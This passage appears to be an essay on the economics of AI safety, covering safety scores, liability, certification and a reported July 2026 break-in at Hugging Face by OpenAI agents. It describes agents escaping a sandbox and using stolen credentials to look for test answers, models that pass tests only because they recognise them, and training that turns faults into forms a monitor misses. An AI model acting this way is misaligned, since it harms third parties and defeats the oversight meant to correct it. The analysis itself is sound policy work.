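Comparing models of similar ability would make such scores more informative. Suppose one model scores 80 when others of similar ability average 78, and a weaker model scores 70 when its peers average 60. The first model has the higher score, but the second model's score is stronger evidence of successful safety work.

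A company that only wants fewer made-up facts can still find a safety score useful if it rises with the model's ability. The correlation matters when a seller uses the score to justify charging more for a cautious model, or as evidence that the model won't harm other people. With weapons safeguards, for example, a more capable model may be better at both refusing dangerous requests and answering them.

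Later studies are consistent with parts of this finding but do not replicate it. In Amin's larger base models, truthfulness rose along with reasoning. But Rabanser and colleagues measured reliability separately from accuracy and found that it improved only slightly as models became much more capable. So researchers can build measures that do not simply track ability, as *Safetywashing* recommends. *Safetywashing* also makes a stricter proposal, to define safety research by goals that are measurably separate from general progress, but this would exclude some improvements that do make AI safer.

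### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the attack involved about 700 agents and lasted roughly two and a half days. The agents had escaped from a sandbox that OpenAI believed was isolated, and used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw to get in. Hugging Face concluded that they were looking for the answers to the test.

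People outside OpenAI bore most of the immediate cost. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says its staff rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen credentials and brought in forensic specialists. The agents had also opened five customer datasets. Hugging Face advised its users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. If 100,000 people each spent ten minutes on this, they would lose nearly 17,000 hours in total, and hardly any of them would ask OpenAI for compensation. According to a statement by Modal's technology chief, quoted by Willison, the agents also ran code on computing resources that belonged to a customer of the cloud company and were open to anyone on the internet.

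While responding to an attack, Hugging Face wanted to use leading commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the models' safeguards blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own computers. Safeguards meant to protect third parties therefore hindered a company under attack, and the commercial providers lost the work to a less restricted model. Hugging Face stressed that this was not an argument against safeguards, and trusted access for security teams might have prevented the problem.

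OpenAI reported that the incident had not affected customer data or the function or availability of its products. So a business that used ChatGPT for contracts and considered only its own interests had little reason to leave. The break-in might have made the business worry about what OpenAI's agents could do on the business's own network, but that would still be a worry about harm to itself.

### What happened to OpenAI's business sales

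OpenAI's business revenue kept growing quickly after the break-in, rising 32% from June to July (Hu, 2026, *OpenAI offers AI for chip design, touts cost advantage over open-source*). But OpenAI didn't disclose its role until 21 July, so most of that growth came too early to show how customers reacted.

The following months are more informative. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI said its annualised business revenue had doubled in the third quarter. Annualised revenue is a company's revenue over a recent period, scaled up to a full year. If this figure and the July figure measure the same thing, business revenue grew by about 52% in August and September together, or 23% a month. That is slower than in July, but it doesn't suggest that customers were leaving in large numbers.

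Despite this fast growth, OpenAI may have lost some sales because of the break-in, and nobody knows how much faster it would have grown otherwise. OpenAI had also cut the price of its cheaper Luna model by 80%, and usage rose about tenfold, which would roughly double that model's revenue.

OpenAI's total annualised revenue then stalled. It was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20% below the company's internal expectations. The *Wall Street Journal* report that Forlini cites attributes this at least partly to the poor reception of GPT-6.2, but OpenAI released that model only in mid-November, so its reception can't explain what happened in October. Stronger competitors are a more likely cause. The break-in is not a convincing explanation, because customers who objected to it would probably have started to leave in August, when business sales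 were still growing fast.

### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the company misled the public about safety and created a public nuisance (interference with rights that a community shares). *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that the company has since strengthened its safeguards and published independent reports. A group of 15 states has also demanded more openness from OpenAI, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (Pennsylvania Attorney General).

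One of California's allegations closely resembles Akerlof's problem. The state says that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. If so, a buyer who read every public disclosure would have known about at most a third of them. Another company that disclosed all its incidents might look more dangerous than OpenAI even if it had fewer.

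The penalties could be trivial or very large, depending on how the court counts violations. California wants $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation of its unfair competition law. The total would be $400,000, which OpenAI earns in about four minutes, if the court counted 80 violations, and $5 billion if it counted a million misled customers. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and change how it works. Court-ordered changes could matter more than the penalties, because they would impose restrictions that customers had not asked for.

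### Making developers pay for harm to others

A predictable rule about who pays for harm can change prices before any harm occurs, while a lawsuit can punish a developer afterward. Suppose a careful developer spends $6 per task and its system causes an average of 50 cents of harm to other people, while a careless rival spends $5 and causes $3 of harm. Which developer has lower costs depends on how much of that harm each has to pay for.

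| Share of external harm the developer pays for | Careful developer's cost per task | Careless developer's cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | $6.00 | $5.00 |
| 40% | $6.20 | $6.20 |
| All | $6.50 | $8.00 |

Without liability, the careless developer can charge less than the careful one, but this reverses if victims recover more than 40% of their losses on average. The careful developer's lower price then gives customers a reason to choose the safer system, even if they don't care about strangers or know that the two systems differ in safety.

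The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). This seems to clearly cover an unplanned attack like the one on Hugging Face, but it fits less well when a person deliberately asks a model for help with a weapon. If the draft became law, most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

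Liability works best for harm that victims can trace. When Hugging Face first disclosed the break-in on 16 July, it did not know whose model had attacked it. It learned more because OpenAI investigated and came forward. If victims can identify the developer in only one case out of four, the developer pays for about a quarter of the harm it causes. Courts could make up for this by awarding four times the damage in the cases that reach them, but that would give developers a strong reason not to come forward.

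A company also can't pay more in damages than it has. A source told Forlini that OpenAI had $130 billion on its balance sheet. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million a year and reduces the yearly chance of a $5 trillion pandemic by one in 100,000. It saves the public an average of $50 million a year. But if OpenAI could lose at most $130 billion, the safeguard saves OpenAI only $1.3 million a year, so even a perfect liability law would not make it worth buying. Compulsory insurance could narrow that gap if insurers, which are now retreating from AI, were willing to sell it. Otherwise, the law would need to require safeguards against the largest disasters directly.

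### What outside testing can certify

A trustworthy certificate addresses Akerlof's problem by letting a careful seller prove the quality of its product. It can also help reduce harm to people outside the sale if a law, an insurer or a large customer requires it. The AIUC-1 certificate that ElevenLabs advertises already does some of this for failures such as made-up facts.

A safety certificate may be worth very little if a model behaves well only when tested. Suppose one model in ten has a dangerous hidden flaw, and a good test passes every sound model but only 20% of flawed ones. Out of 1,000 models, 900 sound ones and 20 flawed ones pass, so the chance that a certified model is flawed falls from 10% to 2.2%. If flawed models can recognise the test and 90 of the 100 pass, the chance falls only to 9.1%. The buyer then learns almost nothing from the certificate, although it looks the same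 as one from the good test.

Inspectors can make such tests harder to recognise by examining real work, reading internal incident reports or looking inside the model for signs of deception. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could do some of this. They might also have found a gap like the alleged one between 80 incidents and 27. Such inspections require far more access than crash tests do, because a crash-test laboratory can buy a car, and the car behaves the same whether or not it is being tested.

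### Safety work that protects people who don't pay for it

Defenders of the commercial argument reasonably reply that customers can pay for protection against rare disasters without intending to. A monitoring system that a bank buys to catch wrong payments may also detect an agent searching for passwords. Interpretability, the study of the internal computations behind a model's answers, might help a lender explain why an AI system rejected a loan application and help researchers detect a model that is hiding something. Revenue from these products pays for tools and for training engineers who can later work on less profitable problems.

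The break-in at Hugging Face provides some support. The company detected it with a system that uses language models to separate real threats from everyday security alarms. Businesses have ample selfish reasons to buy such a system, and this one exposed an attack by hundreds of AI agents.

It is uncertain whether a developer would usually earn more by making its model faster, cheaper or more capable than by improving control of its agents. Companies have already worked so hard on performance that further gains are expensive, while better control may still offer cheap improvements, especially to a small company that can't afford to train the largest models. But this argument supports only the control work that customers want. Ordinary commercial controls can also fail, as when the agents got out of the sandbox in the July test.

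Customers can also stop paying for safety improvements while a model is still dangerous. Suppose a model misbehaves in 100 ways and a monitor detects 80 of them. The developer trains the model until the monitor finds nothing. This training might eliminate 60 of the detected behaviours but only change the other 20 into forms that the monitor misses. With the 20 that were never detected, 40 remain. Customers have paid for a much safer model, but because it now has no known faults, they have no reason to pay for removing the other 40.
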